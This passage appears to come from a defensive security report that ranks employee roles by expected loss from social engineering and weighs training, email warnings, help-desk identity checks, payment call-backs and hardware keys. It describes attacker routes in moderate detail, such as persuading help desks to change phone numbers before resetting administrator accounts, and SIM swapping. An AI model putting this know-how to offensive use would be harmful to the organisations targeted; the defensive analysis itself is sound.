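An executive's assistant may be able to read the executive's email, send messages in the executive's name, make payments with a company card and approve expenses. The software often records these actions under the executive's name, so a list of approvers can omit the assistant who approves expenses. To find these assistants, an employer has to check who has delegated access to a mailbox or knows a shared password.

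Checking the sender's address on a strange request from the chief executive doesn't help much if an attacker controls the executive assistant's account. The message may come from the right mailbox and mention real meetings. Assistants also call the help desk for their bosses. If help desk staff get used to resetting an executive's login at someone else's request, an impostor can request a reset the same way.

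None of the breaches in this section is known to have started with an assistant, so the actual damage and any role for AI remain assumptions. An assistant's score should depend on what they can do. One who only manages a calendar may have little dangerous access, while one who can approve payments should be grouped with the payments staff.

### Why public cases cannot give rates

The number of public breaches involving a role equals the number of deceptive requests that reach it, multiplied by the share that succeed and the share of those successes that become public. Counting known breaches is therefore an unreliable way to rank roles.

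Suppose attackers make 100 calls to help desks, 10 percent of the calls succeed, and half of the resulting breaches become public. That produces five public cases. If they send 10,000 emails to clerks, 1 percent succeed, and one breach in 20 becomes public, that also produces five. The public counts are the same, although the help desks were ten times as susceptible and the clerks received 100 times as many attempts.

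Publicly known cases overrepresent attacks that hit large companies, led to lawsuits or disrupted shops, because these are hard to keep quiet. Norman told MPs he had reason to believe that two other large British companies had recently suffered major attacks without reporting them. Failed attempts are even less visible, so the Clorox transcripts can't show how often the agents made mistakes.

Investigators' statistics have similar limits. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 11 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with voice phishing, compared with 6 percent for email phishing and 32 percent for attacks on software flaws. The 11 percent counts only investigations that identified how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It covers only organizations that called in Mandiant, and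 it includes calls to ordinary employees. It doesn't measure the share of breaches that began at a help desk or the chance that an agent will comply.

Evidence of AI's role in attacks is also patchy. Mandiant reports that attackers use language models for highly personalized social engineering, but it does not consider 2025 the year breaches became "the direct result of AI". Victims may not know whether software wrote a message or spoke on a call.

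Public cases are more useful for testing an access list. An employer can go through the Clorox calls one by one and ask whether its own help desk agents could reset the first account, change the phone number, and then reset an administrator's account. If nobody is sure, the security team can make the same calls using test accounts.

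## Ranking the roles, with a worked example

An employer can't get reliable rates from public cases, so it has to rank its roles using its own estimates. It needs four numbers for each role, and some will be guesses. The top-ranked role often stays the same even if those guesses are fairly inaccurate.

### From four numbers to an expected loss

- *n* is the role's exposure, in requests a year across everyone who holds it.
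- *p* is its susceptibility to one request.
- *c* is the chance that a later control stops the attack after the person has complied.
- *L* is the consequence, expressed as a loss in dollars.

A request causes a loss only if the employee complies and the later controls fail, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *c*). Putting that in place of *p* in the earlier formula gives the chance of at least one successful attack in the year:

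1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

Multiplying that chance by *L* gives the expected loss, the average yearly cost across many similar companies.

The employer should count each control only once. For example, a spam filter counts in *n* and a hardware key in *c*. The employer can estimate *p* from phishing tests for roles that many people hold. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to including computer security in a company's overall risk management, also treats simulated phishing as evidence of likelihood. For *L*, it recommends a business impact analysis that covers more than replacement cost. A stolen product design, for instance, can cost a company future revenue as well as the money it spent on research.

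Some roles expose an organization to several kinds of loss. An attacker might trick a payments clerk into paying a false invoice or into revealing a password, and different controls apply to each. It is best to score the two separately and add the expected losses. The FAIR Institute's *Announcing a FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* similarly describes each risk by its threat, asset, method and effect.

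### Sales, payments and the help desk

All the inputs in this example are invented.

| Role | Requests a year (*n*) | Susceptibility (*p*) | Stopped later (*c*) | Loss (*L*) | Chance of a loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 400 | 0.10 | 0.98 | $0.2 million | 55% | $0.11 million |
| Payments | 40 | 0.04 | 0.90 | $2 million | 15% | $0.30 million |
| Help desk | 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | $20 million | 40% | $7.9 million |

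Sales receives the most requests, complies most often and is most likely to suffer a loss, yet it has the lowest expected loss. The help desk receives one-twentieth as many requests, but its expected loss is about 70 times as high.

The formula counts at most one loss a year, which makes sense if the employer fixes the weakness after the first loss. If every successful attack cost the full amount, the expected losses would be $0.16 million, $0.32 million and $10 million, in the same order.

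The formula can also compare remedies. Halving the help desk's susceptibility would reduce its expected loss to $4.4 million, while raising *c* from 0.50 to 0.95 would reduce it to about $1.0 million. The second change is larger, because the better control lets through only a tenth as many attacks. To match it, training would have to cut the agents' susceptibility from one call in 20 to one in 200. Showing that a real control could reach 95 percent would require evidence about that control.

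Halving susceptibility in sales would save about $44,000 a year, so a course that cost $50,000 a year would lose money even if it achieved that reduction.

### When the inputs are guesses

An employer will usually know some inputs better than others. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change one type of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts and the damage, than about probabilities. The difference is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but it still suggests using wider ranges for *n* and *L* than for *p* and *c*.

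The next table does this for the three invented roles. The lowest expected loss uses the most favorable end of every range, and the highest uses the least favorable.

| Role | *n* | *p* | *c* | *L*, in millions | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 130–1,200 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.96–0.99 | $0.07–$0.6 | $0.004 million | $0.60 million |
| Payments | 13–120 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.80–0.95 | $0.7–$6 | $0.009 million | $5.1 million |
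| Help desk | 7–60 | 0.025–0.10 | 0.25–0.75 | $7–$60 | $0.30 million | $59 million |

Even with all four inputs at their most favorable values, the help desk's expected loss is as high as the original estimate for payments. The ranges overlap, so payments could rank first, but only if several estimates are wrong in the direction that favors that ranking.

Another way to test the ranking is to change one input at a time until two roles tie. Payments would tie with the help desk only if the help desk received about one fraudulent call every 20 months, its agents complied with only 0.15 percent of calls, its later controls stopped 98.5 percent of successful deceptions, or its loss was about $750,000 instead of $20 million. An employer that finds all four implausible can rank the help desk first without more precise measurements.

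The order of sales and payments is much less certain. The two roles would tie if payments staff received 14 requests a year instead of 40, or if later controls stopped 96 percent of attacks on payments staff instead of 90 percent. The employer should treat the roles as equal unless it can narrow the ranges.

The ranking may not need to settle the order of every role. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. If the budget covers only the help desk this year, a study of whether sales or payments comes second would waste money.

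With more roles, a Monte Carlo simulation can do the comparison. It draws a random value from each range, ranks the roles, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each role comes first. This gives less weight to the extreme combinations in the table. Drawing every input independently can make the result look too certain, because someone who overestimates the number of attacks may overestimate the damage too.

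### Attempts that are not independent

Like the earlier version, the formula assumes that requests succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that attackers use the same story all year, and that it fools 10 percent of agents in half of all years and nobody in the other half. Average susceptibility is still 5 percent, but the chance of a loss falls from 40 to 32 percent because the successes come in the same years.

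Dependence can also help the attacker. A help desk whose controls stop half of all successful deceptions might have a day shift that catches every one and a night shift that catches none. An attacker who discovers this will call only at night, which raises the chance of a loss to 64 percent and the expected loss to $12.8 million, although *c* still averages 0.50 across the two shifts.

Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one test email raised the chance of clicking on a later one, and raised it more when the two emails used similar persuasive cues. An attacker who has fooled someone once may therefore have a better chance than the average *p* implies when returning to that person with a similar story.

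### Attackers who change targets

The help desk's 20 calls a year reflect what attackers currently find worthwhile. If the employer protects the help desk, some attackers will target another role, so last year's *n* becomes a poor guide to next year's.

The expected loss from one request, *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, roughly measures a role's appeal to attackers. In the original example, this is $400 for sales, $8,000 for payments and $500,000 for the help desk. Raising the help desk's *c* to 0.95 would reduce its expected loss to $50,000, but it would still be the best target. Its controls would have to stop 99.2 percent of successful deceptions before payments became equally attractive.

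This assumes that attackers gain whatever the employer loses, but much of the damage from a shutdown is lost sales that nobody collects. A diverted payment goes straight to the attackers, so they may switch to payments sooner than these figures suggest.

*Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) models this problem as a game. The employer first chooses how strictly to filter each person's email. The attacker sees these choices and emails a limited number of people, picking those with the highest expected damage after filtering. Stricter filtering also blocks more legitimate mail. In the best defense, many employees are equally attractive targets, because making one of them much safer than the rest would block more of that person's legitimate mail while the attacker wrote to someone else.

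Zhao, An and Kiekintveld (2016), in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, consider a more patient attacker, who wants one credential that several employees can reach. If the filter blocks an email, the attacker sends another. An employee who receives one and isn't fooled becomes alert and can't be fooled later. The attacker's chance of success is

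1 − ∏(1 − *aₖ*),

where *aₖ* is the probability that employee *k* both falls for an email and can reach the credential, and the product covers every employee worth attacking.

The filter doesn't appear in this formula because a persistent attacker eventually gets an email through. The filter protects an employee only if it blocks so many emails that the attacker gives up. Suppose a delivered email has a 5 percent chance of fooling someone, half of those fooled can reach the credential, and the credential is worth $1,000. Each delivered email is then worth $25 to the attacker. If an email costs $6 to write by hand, the filter has to block 76 percent of emails to deter the attacker. If an automated email costs three cents, as it did in the German university experiment, the filter has to block 99.88 percent.

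Real filters do better than this if they learn to recognize a campaign or if security staff respond to the blocked emails. But an employer shouldn't count on the cost of an attack to keep a role's *n* low.

Brown and Cox use a terrorism example to show how a ranking can mislead a defender even if attackers never see it. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance, so a defender using conventional analysis predicts B and spends the whole budget on preventing deaths from it. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't. In that case, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. Criminals who call a help desk to learn its procedures are doing similar research. The employer should therefore keep some of its budget for the second and third roles, unless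 the first is as far ahead as the help desk is here.

### One account that opens another

A stolen sales account may be worth little by itself, but an attacker can use it to write to colleagues. Laszka and colleagues mention an attack on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which attackers took over one employee's personal email account and used it to send an attachment to 16 other employees. One opened it, which infected the computer.

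This follow-on damage belongs in *L*, as it does for a supervisor's account. If a stolen sales account gives an attacker a 2 percent chance of causing the help desk's $20 million loss, *L* for sales rises by $400,000, from $200,000 to $600,000. The expected loss for sales triples to $0.33 million, slightly more than for payments. A small chance of reaching a powerful account can therefore add more to the expected loss than everything in the salesperson's own mailbox.

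These chances are hard to estimate. Papatsaroucha and colleagues found that published assessment methods pay little attention to how human vulnerability spreads between people and systems. An employer can use its access list to trace the possible routes and assign each a range of probabilities. It shouldn't add up the roles' expected losses, because the same $20 million loss would appear under both sales and the help desk.

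### Averages that hide a rare disaster

The help desk's expected loss of $7.9 million is a probability-weighted average. Under the example's assumptions, the company loses either nothing or $20 million in a given year.

Real losses vary much more. Suppose that 19 of every 20 successful attacks on the help desk cost $1 million and the other costs $381 million, about what Clorox claims to have lost. The average is still $20 million, but the chance of the largest loss in any one year is only about 2 percent, so a company has about a 90 percent chance of going five years without one. If it then estimated *L* from its own records, it would probably choose $1 million, and the help desk's expected loss would fall to $0.40 million, barely above that of payments.

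The employer should therefore separately estimate the worst plausible loss and the chance of losing more than it could easily absorb. The FAIR Institute allows results in this form, such as a 50 percent chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next 12 months. Two roles with the same expected loss can differ greatly on these measures. A company might reasonably accept a payments fraud every few years but pay much more than the expected saving to avoid a 2 percent chance of bankruptcy.

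### How published methods differ

Several published methods estimate some or all of the same quantities. The FAIR standard is the closest general match, and it multiplies the frequency of losses by their size. Its susceptibility term corresponds to *p*(1 − *c*). It also separates direct losses from secondary losses, such as fines or departing customers, which have their own probability because they don't follow every attack.

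Murray and colleagues model whole categories of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the harm from each success. One of their nine scenarios covers amateur criminals who use phishing and business email compromise. The method helps judge how AI changes risk across many victims, but it doesn't distinguish the payments team from the help desk. Its link between AI capability and phishing is also weak, because the two benchmarks it relies on test hacking skills, not social engineering. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

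Other methods score behavior alone. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) gives employees points for how they respond to test emails, such as two points for reporting an email and one for not entering data, and averages their scores on the first five emails. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for assessing how likely cyber incidents are, includes an awareness score based on how fully the organization has implemented a weighted list of controls. That score can show that a company has a training program, but not whether its employees would refuse a fraudulent request.

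| Method | What it scores | Counts attempts | Counts damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR Institute | One loss scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Murray and colleagues | One type of attack on many victims | Yes | Yes |
| Laszka and colleagues | One email user | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | A group who can reach the same credential | Derived from the attacker's costs and gains | Yes |
| *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* | One employee's responses to tests | No | No |
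| *MAGIC* (awareness score only) | Security awareness across the workforce | No | No |

A salesperson and a system administrator who respond to the tests in the same way get the same behavior score. An employer can use the score to estimate *p*, but shouldn't use it to rank roles.

### Ranking by consequence alone

The susceptibility of a small, powerful team may be the hardest input for an employer to measure. One response is to leave it out and rank roles by *L* alone. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a method for protecting critical infrastructure, starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" get in. In the formula, this amounts to setting the chance of a successful attack to 1, so that only the damage affects the ranking.

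Damage is often easier to investigate than susceptibility, and a ranking based on it doesn't depend on attackers behaving as they did last year. It also suits organizations such as power companies, where a single successful attack could be intolerable, even if it is unlikely. In the invented example, ranking by *L* gives the same order as ranking by expected loss.

The main objection to ranking by consequence is that it ignores exposure. For example, an engineer could cause a $50 million loss, but attackers might approach them only once every ten years. With the help desk's values for *p* and *c*, the engineer's expected loss is $125,000 a year, less than half that of payments. Ranking by consequence would put the engineer above the help desk and could take money from a team that attackers call every few weeks.

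But the engineer's low exposure might not last. If attackers found the engineer's name and made 20 attempts a year, the expected loss would rise to almost $20 million. Low exposure is a reason to spend less on the role for now, but not to leave it without basic protection.

Ranking by *L* also doesn't reflect improvements in controls. The help desk scores $20 million whether its controls stop half of successful deceptions or 95 percent of them, so it would stay near the top of the list even after the employer had fixed most of the problem.

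The full formula is usually still worth using when *p* has not been measured. The help desk's expected loss is $1.9 million if *p* is 1 percent and $19.7 million if it is 39 percent, the upper limit after six agents pass a test. Both figures are far above the $0.30 million for payments. The employer can shortlist roles by consequence, then apply the formula with wide ranges to decide which to protect first.

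## Choosing protections for the highest-ranked roles

An employer can usually reduce the risk in a high-risk role more by limiting what a deceived employee can do than by training the people who hold the role. Employers often use training, but large trials suggest that it makes people only slightly harder to deceive, if it helps at all.

### What training achieves

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked on a test email, while the fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's.

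The untrained group's click rate averaged 13.8 percent across the ten test emails. At that rate, an attacker needs 21 emails for a 95 percent chance of at least one click, and training raises the number to 24. The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. Among untrained employees, 1.6 percent clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

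Most employees got very little training from these pages. Only people who clicked saw one, more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees finished the material 24 percent of the time. Employees who had just taken the organization's required annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied a course that employees had to take before they were sent a test email. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company to one of three groups and sent each person the email once within three months.

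| Training | Employees | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and a quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, a quiz and interactive exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the untrained group had only 462 people because the company needed most employees to take the course for legal reasons. With a group that small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2-point reduction in clicks to a 3.5-point increase, so the study can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

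Training may do harm. Lain and colleagues showed half of their participants a training page when they fell for a test email. That half went on to perform 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. Of the survey respondents who remembered the page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe, so some may have relied too much on the company's protection. The training was optional, and a compulsory course might have had a different effect.

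*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up trial that found a small benefit from training. According to Ho and colleagues, however, trained employees did no better than people who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed future tests. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists.

### The case for keeping some training

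The most encouraging results come from *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023), a study of three rounds of test emails over six months at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. The click rate fell from 25 to 13 to 7 percent, while the reporting rate rose from 8 to 13 to 18 percent.

Between the first and last rounds, the click rate fell from 32 to 12 percent for personalized emails and from 10 to 5 percent for general ones. The first round contained more personalized emails, which are harder to resist, but that doesn't explain why both rates fell. The emails changed each round, so the later topics may have been less tempting. Without an untrained group, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from training.

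*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a similar decline during a year of continuous training. Unsafe responses fell from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August, then rose to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter. The rate also changed with hiring and vacation periods, and the analysis could not fully separate their effect from that of training.

Better training material might help. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than those who had received one but not finished it. Employees who finished a page of plain text showed no such advantage, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because more careful people finish their training. Hydari and colleagues found that people clicked more after failing a test, but that this increase largely disappeared when the training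 page urged them to report suspicious mail.

Training may also help more against difficult emails. In Rozema and Davis's study, its effect was 9 to 10 points better on hard emails than on easy ones. Training seemed to increase clicks on the easy emails, so it reduced clicks on the hard ones by less than this 9 to 10 point difference. The comparison also depends on about 170 untrained people who received a hard email.

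Fast reporting is probably the best reason to keep some training. Lain and colleagues estimated from observed reporting times that if a phishing email reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, probably at least one within five minutes. During the last five months of their study, the company discovered 252 real phishing campaigns through staff reports. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to examine. Employees also reported more often after the company confirmed that an earlier report had been correct, and this feedback costs much less than a course.

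It is unclear whether training makes people report faster. Rozema and Davis found a median reporting time of 21 minutes, and for 9 of 17 test emails, the first report came before the first click. The group with interactive exercises did worse on this measure than the untrained group, but 17 emails are too few to support a conclusion. CERIAS (2026), a security research center at Purdue University, lists what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with about 4,000 people, in which training changed reporting rates. That effect was not significant in Rozema and Davis's larger sample.

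None of these trials tested phone calls, payment requests or changes to software. A short course is still worthwhile for people who handle such requests, because they need to know what proof to demand and that they may refuse a director who doesn't provide it.

### Warnings, spam folders and disabled links

Measures built into the email system worked better than training. Tolsdorf and colleagues compared 11 of these measures in their second test at the German university hospital, which used the cafeteria voucher email. They sent each version to 587 employees. In the comparison group, 16.5 percent submitted the fake login form.

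The table shows how much each measure changed the submission rate relative to the comparison group. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Measure | All | Medical | Nursing | Administration and IT | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's display name removed | −18% | −12% | +3% | +33% | −51%* |
| "External" tag beside the sender | −24% | −24% | −21% | +50% | −49%* |
| "External" tag in the subject line | −17% | 0% | −10% | +25% | −41%* |
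| "External" banner in the message | −53%* | −35% | −41% | −58% | −67%* |
| All three "external" labels | −58%* | −59% | −62%* | −25% | −64%* |
| Phishing warning, plain text | −80%* | −94%* | −76%* | −75%* | −80%* |
| Phishing warning, colored | −83%* | −77%* | −76%* | −92%* | −87%* |
| Colored warning, sender marked untrustworthy | −94%* | −100%* | −83%* | −100%* | −97%* |
| Delivery to the spam folder | −90%* | −88%* | −86%* | −100%* | −90%* |
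| Links disabled | −61%* | −77%* | −62%* | −8% | −69%* |
| Warning page after a click | −44%* | −12% | −38% | −25% | −69%* |

Phishing warnings and the spam folder worked well in every staff group. How well the other measures worked seems to depend more on the job. For example, disabling links made almost no difference for administration and IT staff, perhaps because office workers are used to copying addresses into a browser.

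That result is based on very small numbers. Only 100 people in administration and IT received each version, and 11 submitted the form when the link was disabled, compared with 12 in the comparison group. The true effect of disabling the link could plausibly be anything from cutting submissions by more than half to nearly doubling them. Submissions in this group were 50 percent higher with the tag beside the sender's name, but that was 18 people instead of 12, which could easily be chance. Even zero submissions among 100 people is compatible with a true rate of 3 percent.

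The "other" staff are the only group for whom all 11 measures had a significant effect. Their submission rate without protection was much higher, so the experiment was better able to detect an improvement. The result doesn't mean that they pay more attention to warnings, and it isn't a good reason to choose different email measures for different departments.

Lain and colleagues had already found in a longer study that warnings had a large effect. Participants who saw no warnings performed 2,994 dangerous actions, those who saw a short warning performed 998, and those who saw a detailed warning listing the reasons for suspicion performed 893. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant, so a short one is probably enough. But the company added these warnings only to its test emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

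A more basic limitation of real warnings is that the email system has to recognize an attack before it can warn anyone. In both experiments, the researchers knew which emails were fake. If a warning cuts submissions by 80 percent but appears on only a quarter of attacks, it cuts total submissions by 20 percent. The spam filter in Czybik and colleagues' experiment missed almost every email, which would make even the best warning nearly useless. AI tools that screen messages may catch more, but their warnings can't help with the attacks they miss.

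"External" labels appear on every email from outside the organization, so they don't depend on detecting an attack. But employees also see them on thousands of harmless messages and may stop noticing them. The labels don't appear on email sent from a colleague's stolen account. Tolsdorf and colleagues did not measure false alarms, and they regard their results as an upper limit on how well the measures would work over time.

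The FBI and CISA recommend disabling links in received emails and suggest adding a banner to emails from outside the organization. The hospital's security team worried that blocking every link would slow people's work. Employees probably wouldn't bother to copy a disabled link for a cafeteria voucher, but they might if they thought their pay depended on it.

### Stricter proof for help-desk resets

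Email warnings can't help an agent dealing with a persuasive caller. Security questions don't help much either, because attackers can find the answers in leaked databases and commercial services, according to the FBI and CISA.

Better proof depends on something the caller can't look up. The agent can hang up and call the number on file, or find the employee's manager in the company directory and ask them to confirm the request. The employee can also visit an office with identification. For an administrator's account, the employer can forbid resets by phone. The software should block the reset until the agent has recorded the proof, so that a hurried agent can't skip the rule.

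The cost is manageable if the employer reserves the strictest checks for powerful accounts. Suppose 200 of a company's 10,000 resets a year involve such accounts, and each check takes an extra hour of staff time. At $50 an hour, the extra time would cost $10,000 a year. The other 9,800 callers can use a quicker call-back.

A call-back fails if the attacker controls the number on file. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to move an employee's number to a SIM card the group holds. An attacker can also ask one help-desk agent to update the phone number and another to reset the password, as Clorox says happened to it. The employer can prevent this second attack by still calling the old number for a week after any change and notifying the employee through every contact route on file.

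Attackers will also look for an easier route. If the identity-checking tool goes down and agents go back to asking for a manager's name, the strict check protects nobody during the outage. A website where employees reset their own passwords can also let attackers bypass the check. The backup procedure has to be at least as hard to pass as the normal one, even if that means some people can't log in until morning.

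Some employees can't wait for account recovery. A hospital could give a locked-out doctor access to patient records for one shift, under a supervisor's name, without registering a new phone or restoring the whole account. An impostor might still see some records, but could not take over the account or use it the next day.

### Call-backs and second approvers for payments

A call-back check is the main protection against a false invoice or a fake request to change bank details. The employee should make the call even if the requester has just been on a video call.

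Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before money moves. It works best if the second person sees separate evidence, such as the old and new account numbers and a record of who confirmed the change. It should cover payments and changes to suppliers' details.

These checks take time but are rarely expensive. If a company makes 1,000 changes to bank details a year and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks take 250 hours, which costs $12,500 at $50 an hour. In the invented example used to rank the roles, payments had an expected loss of $300,000 a year, so the checks would cover their cost if they reduced that loss by about 4 percent.

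Second approvers often become a formality. If the first employee accepts 4 of every 100 fraudulent requests and a careful second approver catches 80 percent of those, fewer than 1 in 100 succeed. But if the second approver examines only a quarter of the requests and approves the rest unchecked, 3.2 in 100 succeed, which is only slightly better than having no second approver. The same story may also persuade both people, especially if the first one vouches for it.

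Attackers also exploit urgency, often by saying that a deal will collapse unless the money leaves today. Some real deals do have deadlines, so the chief executive should tell the payments team in advance that no executive's request is exempt from the call-back. If the company needs an emergency procedure, it should require more people than usual to approve the payment.

A call-back also can't help if the supplier has been deceived or an attacker has taken over its phone system. For very large payments, an employer can send a small amount first and ask a second contact at the supplier to confirm that it arrived.

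### Safer logins and less power for administrators

Phishing-resistant sign-in ties a login to a device or hardware key. The login works only on the website where the user registered that device or key, so a fake page at a different address gets nothing an attacker can use. The FBI and CISA recommend it for as many services as possible, particularly webmail, remote access and accounts that reach critical systems. Ho and colleagues think an organization with limited money may get more from hardware keys than from training.

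The security keys themselves are a small part of the cost. Each administrator needs a spare, and someone has to manage lost keys. Some older systems don't accept keys, so the employer may have to replace those systems or put them behind a newer login.

The most obvious way around a security key is still a help-desk reset. Many services also keep text-message codes as a backup, which an attacker can choose instead of the key. The FBI and CISA list malware that steals browser cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. A stolen cookie can sometimes let an attacker in without the key.

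Least privilege limits the damage when one of these attacks succeeds. An administrator can read email with an ordinary account and do administrative work with a separate one, whose powerful permissions expire after a few hours. Different people can manage logins and backups, so that no single account can both lock the company out and destroy its backups. The FBI and CISA also recommend offline backups, which an attacker can't delete from a stolen account.

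This slows routine work, and people find ways to avoid the delay. An administrator who needs the same permission every day will ask to keep it permanently. Companies also need emergency accounts for when the login system fails, and these often have every permission and weaker protection. Companies should keep their credentials offline, require two people to retrieve them, and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses such an account.

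### Release steps that one developer cannot skip

A developer's account is less dangerous if it can propose a change but not publish it. Another developer reviews the change. A separate build system then turns the approved code into the finished program and signs it, so that customers' computers can verify where it came from. The signing key stays in the build system. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider looks for the certificates companies use to sign software, which is a good reason to keep them off developers' machines.

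Review takes skilled people away from other work and delays each release. For a large team this may add a few hours, but a volunteer who maintains a project alone has nobody to review their changes. A company that depends on such a project can pay for a second maintainer or wait a few days before installing new versions. The npm packages altered in September 2025 would have done little harm to a company that waited, because other developers noticed the changes within hours.

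A waiting period for urgent security fixes leaves customers exposed to known flaws for longer. A company can let such fixes skip the waiting period but still require a second person's approval. Reviewers may approve a long change without reading it closely, particularly if they trust its author. The attacker behind the XZ Utils back door spent two years earning that trust. The people who run the build system can usually change its rules, so they need the same protection as administrators.

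### Whether to concentrate protection

The main reason to concentrate protection on a few roles is that mistakes in those roles can do more damage. If a mistake at the help desk could cost 100 times as much as one in sales, a dollar spent on the help desk usually prevents more damage. Strict identity checks are also tolerable for 12 agents and 200 powerful accounts, but they might bring a company to a halt if they applied to every employee and every task.

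Because Hydari and colleagues found lasting differences between people, an employer could also identify the most likely victims and give them extra help. But extra training may not be enough. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which employees who had failed at least five tests took a mandatory course and still failed more often than their coworkers afterward. A hardware key would protect these people's passwords even if their behavior never changed.

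However, nearly anyone can be deceived eventually. At UC San Diego Health, more than 56 percent of employees clicked on at least one test email over the eight months, and hundreds clicked on the eighth after avoiding the first seven. An employer that protected only known clickers would miss most of its future victims. Attackers can also switch to unprotected roles and use an ordinary account to reach a powerful one. The ranking of roles may also be wrong.

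How widely to apply a control usually depends on how much money or staff time each additional user or request adds. A spam filter or warning banner costs about the same to set up for 50 mailboxes as for 5,000, so there is little reason to limit it to senior staff. A manual identity check takes time on every request, so the employer should save the slowest checks for the most dangerous actions. Hardware keys have to be bought for each person, so administrators, help-desk agents and payments staff should get them first, and everyone else should follow as the budget allows.

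It is also better to attach the strict check to the action than to the job title. If every change of bank details needs a call-back, the rule still applies when a salesperson covers for someone in accounts, and the employer doesn't have to predict whom an attacker will target.

### Testing the protections

The FBI and CISA advise organizations to keep testing their controls in the systems they actually use. Few organizations seem to run these tests by phone. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from Keepnet, which sells such tests, quotes Verizon's researchers as saying they "struggled to find companies" that ran voice simulations. The median click rate was 2 percent in phone-based tests and 1.4 percent in email tests (Verizon, 2026). The phone-based figure includes text messages as well as calls, so it doesn't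 measure how often a help desk would grant an improper reset.

An employer can use authorized test calls to find out whether help desk agents would grant an attacker's request. A senior manager should approve the calls in writing, and the contract with any outside help desk should allow them. The testers should use accounts created for the test, call during different shifts, and stop as soon as the agent grants or refuses the request. Similar tests work for the other roles ranked as most vulnerable.

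| Role | What the tester attempts | Result the employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | Getting a test account reset without the required proof | The agent refuses and reports the call |
| Payments | Changing a test supplier's bank details | Staff call the number on file before they change anything |
| Administrators | Logging in to a test account without its hardware key | Every older login method and recovery route fails |
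| Developers | Publishing a harmless test package from one account | The release waits for a second person |

A few successful tests prove little about human behavior. If agents refuse all of 20 improper requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Testers need 59 refusals in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, assuming agents don't warn one another about the tests. Rules enforced by software are easier to test, because the tester can try each known way around them once and repeat the test whenever the software changes.

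Time to first report measures how quickly the organization would learn of an attack. Rozema and Davis suggest subtracting the time of the first report from the time of the first click, so a positive result means the report came first. The employer should send each test to the same number of people, since a larger group will produce an earlier first click and first report. It should also record how long the security team takes to respond, because a report made within five minutes achieves little if nobody reads it for hours.

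The most useful routine measure for the help desk and payments staff is how often they refuse requests that lack the required proof. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reset requests arrive without it and agents refuse 950 of them. The refusal rate is 95 percent, and someone should investigate the 50 exceptions. Dividing the refusals by all 10,000 requests would give 9.5 percent, which mainly reflects how many callers had the proof. Agents may record checks they never made, so a supervisor should compare a sample of entries with the call recordings.

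Tests can do harm if they humiliate people. Of 530 hospital employees who answered Tolsdorf and colleagues' survey after submitting the fake login form, 60 percent felt at least moderately scared and about 40 percent felt ashamed. The employer should use failed tests to fix the procedure and keep the agents' names out of the results. It should also track how long genuine employees wait for a reset, because managers will demand exceptions if the wait becomes unreasonable.

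## Setting safeguards on AI models and AI agents

An employer's own checks work whether or not the attacker used AI. Companies that offer AI models can make some attacks harder to prepare. Employers that use AI agents to do the work of exposed roles have to limit what those agents can do.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

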